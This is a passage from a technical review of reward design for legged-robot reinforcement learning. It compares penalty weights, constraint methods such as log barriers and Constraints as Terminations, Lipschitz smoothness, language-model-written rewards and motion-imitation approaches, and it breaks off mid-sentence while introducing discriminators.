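*Isaac Sim-to-Real* uses a joint-limit penalty of 100 for the Go1, while the velocity and gait terms provide 20 points. If the program clipped the total reward at zero, the penalty could remove no more than those 20 points. Hitting a joint limit in one step out of fifty would then lower the average reward by at most 0.4 instead of 2, and raising the penalty to 1,000 would make no difference.

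Margolis and Agrawal multiply the task reward by an exponential of the penalties, which avoids such a sharp cut-off. A robot with penalties of 5 still receives slightly less reward than one with penalties of 4. But the difference becomes very small when the penalties are large, so the learning signal is still weak early in training, when the robot moves roughly.

### How one weight disturbs another

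Raising the weight on one reward term lowers the relative importance of all the others. The algorithm can amplify this effect. Kim and colleagues rescale the advantages to a standard spread before each update, so when one term varies enormously, differences in the other terms barely affect the policy.

In one tuning exercise, a simulated quadruped starts with two reward terms, one for moving forward at more than 1 m/s and one for low torque. It moves fast enough but touches the ground with parts other than its feet, slides its feet and does not trot. These faults are then corrected one after another, first with extra reward terms alone and then with constraints.

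In the table, body contact is the fraction of time that something other than a foot touches the ground or another part of the robot. Slip is the average speed of the feet while they are on the ground. Gait mismatch is the average fraction of feet that are down when they should be up, or up when they should be down, so a robot whose gait is unrelated to the prescribed trot scores about 0.5.

| Run | Change | Velocity reward | Body contact | Slip (m/s) | Gait mismatch |
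|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Velocity and torque terms only | 0.94 | 0.32 | 1.10 | 0.50 |
| Reward 1 | Body-contact weight 1 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| Reward 2 | Body-contact weight 100 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 2.10 | 0.50 |
| Reward 3 | Body-contact weight 10,000 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 1.23 | 0.49 |
| Reward 4 | Slip weight 1 added | 0.95 | 0.00 | 1.28 | 0.50 |
| Reward 5 | Slip weight 100 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
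| Reward 6 | Slip weight 10,000 | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Reward 7 | Slip weight 1,000 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Reward 8 | Gait weight 100 added | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Reward 9 | Gait weight 10,000 | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Constraint 1 | Body contact at most 0.025 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 1.44 | 0.51 |
| Constraint 2 | Slip limit of 0.1 m/s added | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Constraint 3 | Gait mismatch limit of 0.025 added | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.024 |

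Fixing one problem made another worse. Raising the body-contact weight to 100 nearly removed body contact but roughly doubled the slip, from 1.10 to 2.10 m/s. The robot may have lifted its lower legs off the ground and slid on its feet instead. A slip weight of 10,000 almost stopped the sliding but cut the velocity reward to 0.78. A slip weight of 1,000 kept the slip at an acceptable 0.09 m/s, until the gait term raised it to 0.12 m/s.

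The effect of a weight was also far from proportional to its size. A gait weight of 100 changed almost nothing, while 10,000 produced a trot. If a run shows no change, an engineer cannot easily tell whether the weight is too small or the term's code has a bug.

The terms still interacted under constraints. Adding the limit on body contact raised slip from 1.10 to 1.44 m/s, and adding the limit on gait mismatch lowered the velocity reward from 0.95 to 0.92. But the slip limit still applied when the gait limit was added, so slip rose only to 0.09 m/s and stayed acceptable. The final constrained policy was slightly better than the final reward-only policy in velocity, slip and gait, and took a third as many runs.

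Kim and colleagues designed this exercise to show the advantage of their own method, and it favours that method. The reward-only version needed a body-contact weight of 10,000, yet they then started its slip weight at 1 and its gait weight at 100. An engineer who had learned from the body-contact runs could have started both at 10,000 and skipped three of the nine runs. The constrained version, by contrast, used a suitable limit every time. Limits are easier to guess because they have physical units, but the first guess isn't always right. In their main experiments, Kim and colleagues chose the limits for slip and unwanted body motion from training logs.

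The table also has only one result for each setting, so some of the smaller changes may be random variation. The weights are hard to interpret too. If they are taken literally, a slip of 0.09 m/s with a weight of 1,000 would deduct 90 per step, while the velocity reward is about 1, so the robot would do better by standing still. The code probably scales the terms in a way the paper does not report. The exercise is good evidence that reward terms interfere with each other, but weak evidence that constraints cut tuning work to a third.

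### Tuning habits

Reported tuning times vary widely. Hwangbo and colleagues spent about two days tuning the cost terms for walking, while Kim and colleagues write that tuning the reward for a robust controller often takes several months.

The simplest way to diagnose bad weights is to record each reward term separately. LeggedGym-Ex logs the total of every term in each episode, which makes some faults easy to recognise. A robot that stands still shows a nearly perfect turning reward, a poor speed reward and an air-time reward of zero. A robot that walks badly could have the same overall total, 58% of the maximum.

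**Penalties that grow during training.** Zhu and colleagues set the weights of their regularisation terms to zero at the start and raise them linearly over the first 10,000 training steps. They do this to speed up learning. One of these terms deducts 10 when too few feet are on the ground, almost as much as the 10.5 that perfect tracking earns. At full strength from the start, it would cancel most of the reward for a clumsy first hop in the right direction. (The paper defines "too few" as fewer than three, which would penalise an ordinary trot, so the printed threshold is probably a mistake.)

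Increasing a penalty's weight during training makes the training curves harder to read, because the total reward can fall while the robot's movement improves. It also gives the policy time to learn habits that the full penalty will later discourage, and if the weight rises too slowly, the policy may have to unlearn much of what it has learned.

Engineers can also train a policy in stages, making the task harder each time. For the ANYmal-D robot, He and colleagues first trained a policy on simpler terrain with perfect perception, then added harder terrain and sensor errors. They compared it with two policies trained in a single stage, one on all the terrains with perfect perception and the other on only the simpler terrains with sensor errors. The two-stage policy reached harder terrain levels in training and had a higher overall success rate.

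That comparison tests the order of terrains and sensor errors, not the reward weights, so it only indirectly supports introducing penalties gradually. However, the terms that keep the robot's joints still while it stands also start only in the second stage. By then the robot can already walk, so training is less likely to settle on standing still.

Zhang, Klemm and colleagues increase the difficulty continuously. Over the first fifth of training, they raise the errors in the terrain map from zero to their maximum and widen the robot's starting direction from straight towards the goal to any direction.

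The same team set the weights of their penalties to powers of ten, such as 0.001, 0.01 or 1, and aimed to keep each penalty's contribution 10 to 100 times smaller than the task rewards. Their torque penalty is the sum of squared torques multiplied by 0.00001. If twelve joints each exert 20 newton-metres, the total penalty is 0.048, about a hundredth of the reward of 5 for moving towards the goal.

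Tuning the weights finely would have been impractical. Training the policies for ANYmal-D took about 60 GPU-days, or more than a week on eight GPUs, so nine tuning runs would have taken over two months. The team reports that the coarse weights were enough for successful learning. Finer tuning might have produced better movement, but both robots crossed difficult terrain outside the simulator with these weights.

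### Moving weights to another robot

Kim and colleagues tested how well weights carry over to another robot, using a reward of twelve terms that they had tuned carefully for Raibo. They used it to train ANYmal C, which is about twice as heavy and has differently shaped legs, and adjusted only the torque weight for the robot's mass. ANYmal C followed commands poorly, and its joints moved far from the default pose. The reward included a term to discourage such joint movement, but its contribution on ANYmal C was too small compared with the other terms.

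With three reward terms and a set of constraints, ANYmal C followed commands about as well as Raibo when the reward used a squared error. With an exponential kernel, the tracking error was about 50% higher on ANYmal C (0.547) than on Raibo (0.367). Kim and colleagues still say that the ability to transfer was maintained. The constraints seem to have reduced the loss in tracking performance but not eliminated it.

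They also had to tune the torque weight for other robots, even though their formula already adjusts it for mass:

$$k = \hat{k}\,\frac{m_{\text{Raibo}}}{m}$$

Here $k$ is the weight used in training, $m$ is the robot's mass and $\hat{k}$ should ideally be the same for every robot. In practice, $\hat{k}$ was 0.005 for Raibo, 0.025 to 0.03 for the small quadrupeds Go1 and Mini Cheetah, and 0.001 for the humanoid Atlas. A likely reason is that the sum of squared torques grows roughly with the square of the mass, as in the comparison of ANYmal with the A1, while the formula divides by the mass only once. A constant $\hat{k}$ would therefore make the penalty too heavy for large robots and too light for small ones, which is consistent with the researchers having to use a smaller value for Atlas and larger ones for the small quadrupeds.

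Penalties transfer more easily between robots when their formulas include each robot's limits. Zhang, Klemm and colleagues used one set of reward weights for the four-legged ANYmal-D and the two-legged TRON1. They penalise contact forces only above the robot's body weight, and joint positions, speeds and torques only near each joint's limits. A designer who changes robots can then update these values from the data sheet instead of searching for new reward weights. Their plain penalties on torque and joint motion don't adjust to the robot in this way, but they are small enough that reward weights wrong by a factor of a few may not matter.

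When one network controls several robots, different reward scales cause a further problem. *Morphology-Conditioned World Model for Cross-Embodiment Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) describes a network that learns to predict the movement and rewards of various quadrupeds, so that a policy can train on its predictions. The robots have different penalty weights to suit their hardware, and without correction, those with the largest rewards would dominate the network's training. The program therefore tracks the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of each robot's returns (its summed rewards) and divides the robot's rewards by that range whenever it exceeds 1. This puts the robots on a similar scale, but it divides all of a robot's reward terms by the same number, so their ratios don't change and an engineer still has to choose suitable penalty weights for each robot.

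## Constraints, shorter rewards and automatic tuning

Engineers who want fewer weights to tune can turn penalties into constraints, leave terms out, or let a program choose the terms and weights. None of these methods requires recordings of natural movement. With each one, though, the designer still has to make many of the same decisions in a different form, so it matters whether that form makes them easier.

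### Limits instead of penalties

A constrained decision problem separates what the policy should maximise from what it must respect. In the standard form, called a constrained Markov decision process, each constraint $k$ has a cost $C_k$, which the program computes at every time step, and a limit $d_k$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{C_k}(\pi) \le d_k \ \text{ for every } k$$

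As before, $J$ is the expected discounted sum of rewards, and $J_{C_k}$ is the same sum for the cost. A policy penalized for foot slip can slip more if it gains enough speed in return, but if slip is a constraint, no gain in speed makes up for exceeding the limit.

Kim and colleagues use two types of constraint. A probabilistic constraint limits how often the robot is in an unwanted state, so its cost function is 1 in that state and 0 otherwise. An average constraint limits the mean of a physical quantity. They use an average constraint for slip because a foot always slides a little on a slippery floor, whatever the policy.

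A probabilistic constraint allows violations but limits how often they occur. The limit for body contact is 0.025 and the policy runs at 100 Hz, so something other than a foot may touch the ground in 2.5 time steps per second on average. The constraint on the joints is looser than it looks, because each of the twelve joints adds only 1/12 to the cost when it leaves its permitted range. One joint could therefore be out of range 30% of the time if the others stayed within theirs.

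To enforce the limits, Kim and colleagues add a logarithmic barrier to the objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi) + \frac{1}{t} \sum_k \log\left(d_k - J_{C_k}(\pi)\right)$$

The logarithm falls without limit as a cost approaches its maximum. Near any given policy, the barrier acts like an ordinary penalty on the cost with a weight of

$$\frac{1}{t\,(d_k - J_{C_k})}.$$

The setting $t$ is 100 for all their robots. The weight is then 0.01 when the cost is 1 below its limit, 0.1 when it is 0.1 below and 1 when it is 0.01 below. The program also rescales the advantages for each cost, so these figures show how the penalty changes near the limit but not its actual strength. A constraint that the robot satisfies easily hardly affects training, so an engineer can leave it in place.

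The logarithm is undefined when the cost is above the limit, as it usually is for an untrained robot. The program therefore sets a temporary limit just above the current cost and lowers it as the policy improves. For example, if the actual limit is 10 and the current cost is 50, the temporary limit is 50.2.

These additions have their own settings. When Kim and colleagues made $t$ ten times larger, the cost for unwanted body motion ended at 0.45, above its limit of 0.35. When they made the margin of the temporary limit ten times larger, that cost ended at 0.44. With $t$ ten times smaller, the robot stayed well within every limit but followed commands less accurately. Still, one pair of settings worked for all their robots, which is not true of most reward weights.

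### Eleven constraints on seven robots

The reward has three terms, which encourage following commands, low torque and smooth actions. The table lists the constraints that replace all other reward terms, their limits for the quadruped Raibo and the humanoid Atlas, and the values Raibo reached in simulation.

| Constrained quantity | Limit, Raibo | Limit, Atlas | Reached by Raibo |
|---|---|---|---|
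| Joint angles out of range | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.015 |
| Joint speeds out of range | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.004 |
| Joint torques out of range | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.001 |
| Body contact | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.002 |
| Body height or tilt out of range | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.009 |
| Feet out of step with the prescribed gait | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Unwanted body motion | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Foot slip | 0.2 m/s | 0.5 m/s | 0.15 m/s |
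| Foot clearance at mid-swing | at least 7 cm | at least 15 cm | 11 cm |
| Height of the highest foot | 11 cm | 20 cm | 9 cm |
| Left-right asymmetry | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.07 |

Kim and colleagues trained policies this way for six quadrupeds and Atlas, with robot masses from 11 to 135 kg. The torque weight was the only reward weight they changed between robots, and all seven policies satisfied every constraint.

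The constraints did need adjusting, however. Kim and colleagues scaled the limits on foot and body height to the size of each robot and allowed Atlas more slip because its feet are boxes rather than spheres. They took the joint speed and torque limits automatically from each robot's description file. But to stop Atlas from spreading its legs while walking, they set the range of its hip joints by watching videos of the robot online, which is a judgement about style, much like choosing a posture term.

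Some limits are easier to choose than others. A foot clearance of 7 cm is easy to picture, but the limit on unwanted body motion is harder to interpret because it applies to an average of vertical speed in metres per second and roll and pitch rates in radians per second.

Only Raibo and Mini Cheetah walked outside the simulator. They crossed slippery hills, stairs, piles of leaves and loose planks, and Raibo climbed a slope of about 32 degrees at 1 m/s. In about 25 minutes of outdoor recordings from Raibo, the costs for joint angle, speed and torque were 0.007, 0.001 and 0.002, all well below the limit of 0.025. The robot's sensors could not directly measure the other constrained quantities.

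Changing a constraint also changed the behaviour in a predictable way. Mini Cheetah switched from trotting to bounding when the team changed the foot timing in the gait constraint, and learned to crawl under an obstacle when they changed the permitted body height and hip angles. The reward weights stayed the same. This is more direct evidence that constraints make engineering easier than the comparison of nine tuning runs with three, because it doesn't depend on how skilfully someone tunes the reward used for comparison.

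Constraints did not improve accuracy on Raibo. A controller with twelve hand-tuned reward terms had a command-tracking error of 0.359, compared with 0.498 for one with three terms and eleven constraints. Switching to an exponential kernel closed nearly all of that gap. Constraints did have an advantage on ANYmal C, where the twelve-term reward worked poorly, so their clearer benefit appears to be saving work on a second robot.

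A constraint can also prescribe a robot's behavior as closely as a reward does. Kim and colleagues' policy receives a clock for each leg, and the gait constraint specifies when each foot should be on the ground. *LoComposition* (2026) uses constraints only for operating limits and relies on an energy term to shape the quadruped's gait.

### Constraints as terminations

Barrier methods need an estimate of the future cost of every constraint. Kim and colleagues get these from one network with an output for each constraint, which keeps the extra computation to about a tenth of the time spent on everything else. The method that Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) introduced in *CaT*, short for Constraints as Terminations, needs no such estimates. If the robot violates a constraint, it loses a share of all its future reward, as if the episode had ended with some probability. The share is

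$$\delta = \max_i\; p_i^{\max}\, \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{c_i^+}{c_i^{\max}},\, 0,\, 1\right),$$

where $c_i^+$ is the amount by which the robot exceeds limit $i$, $c_i^{\max}$ is a running average of the largest recent violation, and $p_i^{\max}$ is the highest probability allowed for that constraint. The simulated robot carries on walking. The program only multiplies the reward from that step onwards by $1 - \delta$.

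Suppose a joint with a limit of 3 newton-metres exerts 3.6, the largest recent violation is 1.2, and $p_i^{\max}$ is 0.25. Then $\delta$ is $0.25 \times 0.6/1.2$, or 0.125. If the robot earns 1 per step and the discount factor is 0.99, a single violation of this size lowers its expected return from 99 to about 87, and one at every step lowers it to about 6.5.

This formula avoids two problems with penalty weights. Dividing by the largest recent violation cancels the units, so it doesn't matter whether the program measures torque in newton-metres or kilonewton-metres. The robot also loses a share of its reward rather than a fixed amount, so doubling the task reward doubles the loss. As the robot improves and the largest violation shrinks, the same excess torque takes away a larger share of the reward.

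The designer still chooses $p_i^{\max}$. Chane-Sane and colleagues set it to 1 for hard constraints, which are those on knee and body collisions and on the force under each foot. For soft constraints, they raise it from 0.05 to 0.25 during training, much as some engineers raise penalty weights.

The distinction matters because the robot learned nothing when every constraint was hard. There are more than 60 constraints, counting each joint and foot separately. If an untrained robot violated each of them independently in only 5% of steps, it would satisfy all of them in fewer than 5% of steps, so it would rarely receive any reward to learn from. A version that ended the reward completely at any violation failed in the same way.

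On flat ground in simulation, CaT earned an average reward of 683 and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. P3O, another constrained method, earned 593 and exceeded the limit 8% of the time. The CaT team used their own reproduction of P3O and had to turn two of its constraints back into rewards to make it learn, so these results are weaker evidence for CaT than they appear.

They then tested three versions on a real Solo-12, which should not exert more than 3 newton-metres at any joint. External cameras tracked its position so that the program could look up the terrain's shape. Each figure comes from four training runs with ten attempts per obstacle.

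| Version | Stairs, forwards | Stairs, sideways | Slope | 24 cm platform | Average | Time above torque limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity tracking as a reward | 100% | 42.5% | 97.5% | 77.5% | 79.4% | 0.5% |
| Velocity tracking as a constraint | 97.5% | 85% | 95% | 85% | 90.6% | 1.7% |
| Style constraints active on all terrain | 50% | 40% | 30% | 17.5% | 34.4% | 3.7% |

The first two versions apply style constraints, such as keeping the body level, only on flat ground. A robot climbing a platform almost as high as itself has to tilt, and enforcing a level body everywhere cut the success rate by more than half. The designer therefore has to choose both a constraint's limit and where it applies. A penalty with a modest weight would at least let the robot tilt when the reward for climbing outweighed the penalty.

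Making velocity tracking a constraint, with a tolerance of 0.2 m/s, instead of a reward doubled the success rate on stairs taken sideways, where the robot trained with the reward often did not start. With the constraint, the robot also exceeded its torque limit more often.

### What a list of constraints leaves out

Leaving out a constraint has the same effect as leaving out a reward term. *SoloParkour*, which Chane-Sane and colleagues developed on the same robot, uses a single reward for progress and at least fourteen kinds of constraint. The real Solo-12 climbed a 40 cm step in 85% of trials, leapt a 35 cm gap in 70% and crawled under a 20 cm high bar in every trial. It stayed largely within its motor limits but probably exceeded the current its batteries could deliver. The team had not anticipated this and had included no battery current limit in the simulator or the constraints. They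 suspect the trials damaged the batteries.

CaT also needs future reward to be positive, because it punishes violations by taking that reward away. A robot with a negative total would gain by violating constraints, just as it can gain by falling. *SoloParkour* therefore adds a bonus of 0.5 at every step and clips negative totals to zero. The bonus partly brings back the old problem of rewarding a robot for standing still. At a commanded 0.5 m/s, such a robot earns nothing for progress but collects half of the maximum total. A constraint on the number of feet on the ground discourages this, but only on flat ground and the easiest levels.

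Few studies have examined how constraints and reward terms interact. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) favours Constraints as Terminations (CaT) for its simplicity, but points out that earlier work had not examined how the terminations affect the design of the reward terms they scale.

### A reward with fewer than ten terms

Seo and colleagues keep the weighted sum and make it shorter. Their 15-minute walking policies for the G1 and T1 use fewer than ten terms, where humanoid rewards often have more than twenty. The terms cover:

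- forward and sideways speed, and turning rate
- the height of the swinging foot
- deviation from a default pose
- feet that cross or point in different directions
- staying up
- tilt of the torso
- abrupt changes in action

Reward terms interfere with one another, so shortening the list reduces the work more than proportionally. Twenty terms form 190 pairs that could conflict, while nine form 36. Seo and colleagues also use nearly the same terms for both robots and three learning algorithms.

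Much of what a longer reward would specify appears in other parts of their training program.

| Design decision | Where it appears | Term it could replace |
|---|---|---|
| Walk evenly on both legs | Mirrored copies of the training data (symmetry augmentation) | Left-right symmetry |
| Stay off knees and hands | The episode ends if anything but a foot touches the ground | Collision penalty |
| Learn to stay up before moving neatly | Penalty weights rise as episodes get longer | None, but it makes heavy penalties usable |
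| Stand still when told to | One command in five is zero | Standing-still terms |
| Keep joints within their range | Bounds on the policy's output, taken from the joint limits | Joint-limit penalty |
| Recover from shoves | Random pushes every 5 to 10 seconds | Some of the stability terms |

The default pose term also contains many design choices, even though it is listed as one term. It pulls every joint towards an angle the designer chose, so it specifies how far the knees should bend and where the arms should hang.

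Most of these decisions are easier than choosing a weight. An engineer can mirror the data or end an episode on knee contact without knowing how large the torque penalty is. The penalty schedule is an exception because it still needs final weights and a rate of increase.

Seo and colleagues say that they add a reward term only if it is necessary, but they do not report removing the terms one by one. Their published tests vary the learning algorithm, including the discount factor, network normalisation and the number of simulated robots. The paper does not list the reward weights, although the code is public. The learning curves for walking show only how well the robot tracks linear velocity. The results show that a short reward can produce a humanoid that walks outside the simulator, but not that every remaining term is needed or that the robot moves as well as it would with twenty terms.

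Long rewards are still common despite this recipe. In their July 2026 review, Frey and colleagues write that reinforcement learning for legged robots often requires extensive reward shaping. They suggest reducing it through imitation, foothold tracking or rewards for reaching a position.

### Rewards written by language models

A language model can write a reward as code, which a training run then tests. The best-known such system is Eureka. According to *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026), its rewards matched or exceeded human-designed ones on tasks including locomotion and handling objects with a robot hand. Text2Reward turns a plain-language description into a reward. DrEureka, a 2024 successor to Eureka, extends the approach to the transfer from simulation to a real robot.

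An automatic search of this kind needs a measure of which reward produced the better robot. If that measure is distance covered, the vibrating A1 would score very well. The designer must then either write a measure that detects such behaviour or watch the results, as engineers already do when tuning by hand. Automatic search still helps because a program can try many more rewards than a person can.

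*Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* gives the language model a smaller role. Its agent improves a quadruped's policy over a series of experiments by copying reward terms from published code into its own program and tuning them. People have already found these terms useful, so the agent benefits from their experience but probably also repeats their omissions.

*From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion* (2026) uses language models to propose rules but takes the numbers in them from expert data, on the view that the models should not pick the numbers. GPT-5.5 and Qwen 3.6 propose the rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing how quantities change over time. For example, a rule might state that a foot rises to at least height $h$ in every swing. The program sets $h$ from recorded expert trajectories and discards rules that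 the expert systematically breaks.

The reward is then the margin by which the robot satisfies the rules. If $h$ is 5 cm and the foot rises to 7 cm, the margin for this rule is 2 cm, and if it rises to only 4 cm, the margin is −1 cm. The actual system uses a smoothed version so that the policy can learn from small improvements. The numbers have physical units, as they do with constraints, but the method needs an expert that already walks well. It has also run only in simulation, so nobody knows yet whether its rules would stop a policy from exploiting the simulator.

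### Weights that change during training

Some algorithms adjust the weights while the robot learns. Lagrangian methods, an older way to handle constraints, give each cost a weight $\lambda_k$ and update it after every batch:

$$\lambda_k \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \lambda_k + \eta\,(J_{C_k} - d_k)\right)$$

The weight rises while the cost exceeds its limit and falls when the cost is below it, at a rate set by $\eta$. This automates the adjustment an engineer would make after watching a robot slip too much. But because the weight keeps rising for as long as the robot is over the limit, the weight may be far too large by the time the robot complies. Kim and colleagues avoided these methods because training is often unstable and depends on the initial weights.

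Effort Weight Adaptation applies a similar idea to one term. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that Schumacher and colleagues developed it for a reward that combines walking speed with penalties for effort and pain. Because a heavy effort penalty discourages the robot from walking at all and a light one permits a wasteful gait, the method uses a rule of thumb to adjust the weight during training. The 2026 paper reformulates the same problem with constraints, again replacing a weight with a limit.

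An operator can also choose the weights after training. The program would draw random weights for every episode and give them to the policy as inputs, so that one network learned a range of compromises, for example between speed and energy use. The operator could then adjust the weights on the finished robot within seconds instead of training again. Margolis and Agrawal's gait parameters work similarly, but they are targets rather than weights. The operator would still have to find a good combination, and the network would have to learn every compromise in the range, including many that nobody wants.

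### Smoothness built into the policy

The action-rate penalty is a natural candidate for replacement, because almost every reward has one and its best weight differs between robots. A policy trembles when a small change in its input causes a large change in its output. Limiting that sensitivity directly should therefore stop the trembling. A function $f$ is called Lipschitz continuous if there is a number $L$ such that

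$$\lVert f(x_1) - f(x_2) \rVert \le L\,\lVert x_1 - x_2 \rVert$$

for any two inputs. If $L$ is 2, noise of 0.01 radian in a measured joint angle can move a joint target by at most 0.02 radian. With a PD stiffness of 20 newton-metres per radian, that changes the torque by 0.4 newton-metres. If $L$ is 20, the same noise can change the torque by 4.

A Lipschitz-constrained policy is one trained to keep $L$ small. *DAMP* (2026), which trains a humanoid, does this with an extra term in PPO's training objective:

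$$\mathcal{L}_{GP} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \nabla_s \log \pi(a \mid s) \rVert^2\right]$$

The term measures how strongly the probability of an action $a$ depends on the state $s$. Unlike a reward, it is a formula in the network's parameters, so the program can calculate exactly how to reduce it without trying actions in the simulator.

The term still needs a weight, and the size of the penalty depends on exploration noise as well as smoothness. For a policy with one input and one output that explores with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the term equals the squared slope of the policy divided by $\sigma^2$. If $\sigma$ halves during training, as it may when a policy becomes more certain, the penalty for the same slope quadruples.

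*Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) replaces the penalty with a limit on how much the network's layers can amplify their input, enforced by rescaling the layers. It presents this as a better way to suppress rapid changes in the output. The designer chooses the limit instead of a penalty weight.

Either way, *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026) notes that earlier humanoid work typically used the same bound for all inputs and outputs. A walking robot needs to react strongly when its body tips over and weakly to noise in a wrist sensor, but a uniform bound limits both responses equally.

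A recent comparison suggests that this is a real drawback. Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues (2026), in *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion*, trained the G1 with several methods and measured how smoothly its arms moved on flat ground in simulation. Lower numbers mean smoother motion.

| Method | Action rate, arms | Joint acceleration, arms |
|---|---|---|
| Basic action-rate penalty | 4.57 | 19.4 |
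| Smoothness rewards | 1.72 | 7.3 |
| Lipschitz-constrained policy | 1.76 | 8.4 |
| CaT | 1.63 | 7.2 |
| Logarithmic barrier | 1.57 | 7.9 |
| DeCap, without early warning | 0.83 | 4.0 |
| DeCap | 0.65 | 3.8 |

For the arms, ordinary smoothness rewards did about as well as the Lipschitz penalty, CaT and the barrier. For the legs and waist, they did better than the Lipschitz penalty and CaT, with an action rate of 5.9 against 8.8 and 6.7 respectively. The test comes from a paper proposing a competing method, and the other methods may not have been run at their best settings. But the results don't support the idea that a constraint or a Lipschitz penalty inherently produces smoother motion than a well-chosen reward.

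Panchal and colleagues' own method, DeCap, builds on CaT and sets separate limits for the arms and for the legs and waist. The arms may accelerate at up to 20 radians per second squared and the legs at up to 600, because the legs must absorb shocks. DeCap also starts to cut future reward when a quantity reaches 70% of its limit. An arm joint at 85% of its limit already reduces the robot's future reward by 37.5%, so the effective limits are well below the printed ones.

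Most of the improvement over CaT appeared even without this early warning, so it probably comes from treating the arms separately. A weighted reward could also treat them separately, with one smoothness weight for the arms and another for the legs. On the real G1, walking over grass, gravel and slopes, DeCap reduced the action rate of the arms by a factor of 2.5 compared with smoothness rewards. It used the same limits on all the terrains.

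DeCap's reward contains no smoothness terms, but it keeps at least eight others, including one for body height with a weight of 10. Panchal and colleagues chose the limits by recording how the joints moved under an existing policy. They set the leg limits near the observed range and made the arm limits tighter. Someone must therefore train an acceptable walking policy before the constraints can replace part of the reward. *HWC-Loco* (2025) instead takes its constraints from recordings of human movement, which removes the need for hand-written posture terms.

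## How an adversarial motion prior learns a style reward

A recording of a trotting dog captures its gait, posture, swing height and way of landing, which an engineer would otherwise have to specify with separate reward terms or constraints. The most direct way to use the recording is motion tracking, which rewards the robot for matching the recorded pose at the recorded moment. An adversarial motion prior (AMP) instead rewards movement that a trained network cannot distinguish from the recordings, regardless of when it occurs.

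### Matching a clip moment by moment

Much of today's motion tracking follows the method that Peng, Abbeel and colleagues (2018) introduced in *DeepMimic*. They trained simulated characters, among them a model of the humanoid robot Atlas, to reproduce short clips of recorded movement. A clock called the phase runs from 0 at the start of the clip to 1 at the end and determines which recorded pose is due. The policy receives the phase as an input, and the reward for imitation is

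$$r = 0.65\,e^{-2E_{\text{pose}}} + 0.1\,e^{-0.1E_{\text{speed}}} + 0.15\,e^{-40E_{\text{limbs}}} + 0.1\,e^{-10E_{\text{centre}}}$$

Each $E$ is a sum of squared differences between the character and the clip. The four sums cover joint angles, joint speeds, the positions of the hands and feet, and the position of the centre of mass.

Suppose the clip shows a person walking at 1.2 m/s, and a humanoid trained on it receives a command to walk at 0.6 m/s. After a quarter of a second, the robot is 0.15 m behind the clip. Both hands and both feet are about 0.15 m out of place, so the limb term falls from 1 to 0.03. After a full second, the robot is 0.6 m behind, and the centre-of-mass term has also fallen to 0.03. These two terms make up a quarter of the reward, and the robot loses nearly all of that quarter for as long as it obeys the command.

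The pose term, which has the largest weight, depends on how the robot slows down. If the robot takes shorter steps in the original rhythm, it keeps most of the pose reward. If it takes the original steps at half the rhythm, it is only halfway through its cycle when the clip completes one, and its left leg is where its right leg should be. With hips that swing 0.4 radian to either side, each hip can then be off by 0.8 radian, which lowers the pose term to 0.08. The reward is therefore higher for shorter steps in the original rhythm, whether or not they suit the robot.

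A task reward for speed does not remove the conflict, because the policy can earn the full task and imitation rewards together only when the commanded speed matches the clip's. The steering task in *DeepMimic* mostly avoids this problem because the user chooses a direction, and the character loses reward for moving too slowly but not for moving too fast.

*BeyondMimic* (Liao, Truong and colleagues, 2025) relaxes the position targets. It places the recorded pose at the robot's own horizontal position and turns it to the robot's heading, so a robot that has drifted can still match the pose. The target velocities still come from the clip, and the episode ends if a hand or foot strays too far from its recorded height. With this reward, real humanoids performed cartwheels, jumping spins and sprints. Tracking makes the reward much shorter, with only three penalties, on joint limits, abrupt actions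 and self-collision. But it does not provide steering, so Liao and colleagues train a second network on the behaviour of the tracking policies to make the robot follow a joystick. This network is a diffusion model, which generates movement by removing noise step by step.

Another remedy is to record more clips, but the number needed grows quickly. Ten forward speeds, ten sideways speeds and ten turning rates give 1,000 combinations, before counting the transitions between them. For *HuMBLE*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) recorded about three hours of human locomotion and still found that a policy trained only on those movements can fail on commands the recordings barely cover. They first train a tracking policy, then teach a second policy to reproduce its movements from a speed command alone, and finally train the second policy on a wider range of commands. Three humanoids can walk and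 run under joystick control with the resulting policy, so tracking can produce a steerable robot, but it needs extra training stages.

### From a clip to a distribution

A way to imitate without a clock already existed in 2016. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, treat imitation as matching how often the expert and the policy visit each state and take each action there. The name for this quantity is the occupancy measure, and *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) gives its formula as

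$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, P(s_t = s \mid \pi).$$

The sum counts the visits to state $s$, with later visits discounted, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of taking action $a$ in that state. If a recorded foot is in the air 40% of the time and the robot's foot only 20%, the two distributions differ. If the robot starts its first step half a second later than the recording, the distributions hardly differ, whereas a tracking reward would register an error at every moment.

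Matching the recordings exactly would be too strict, because they are finite and omit almost every possible state. Ho and Ermon point out that an exactly matching policy could never visit a missing state, even one missing only for lack of data. They therefore train a network called the discriminator to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the policy's. Like other networks, it gives similar outputs for similar inputs, so it can also score states between the recorded ones.

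The discriminator $D$ outputs a number between 0 and 1, and training maximises

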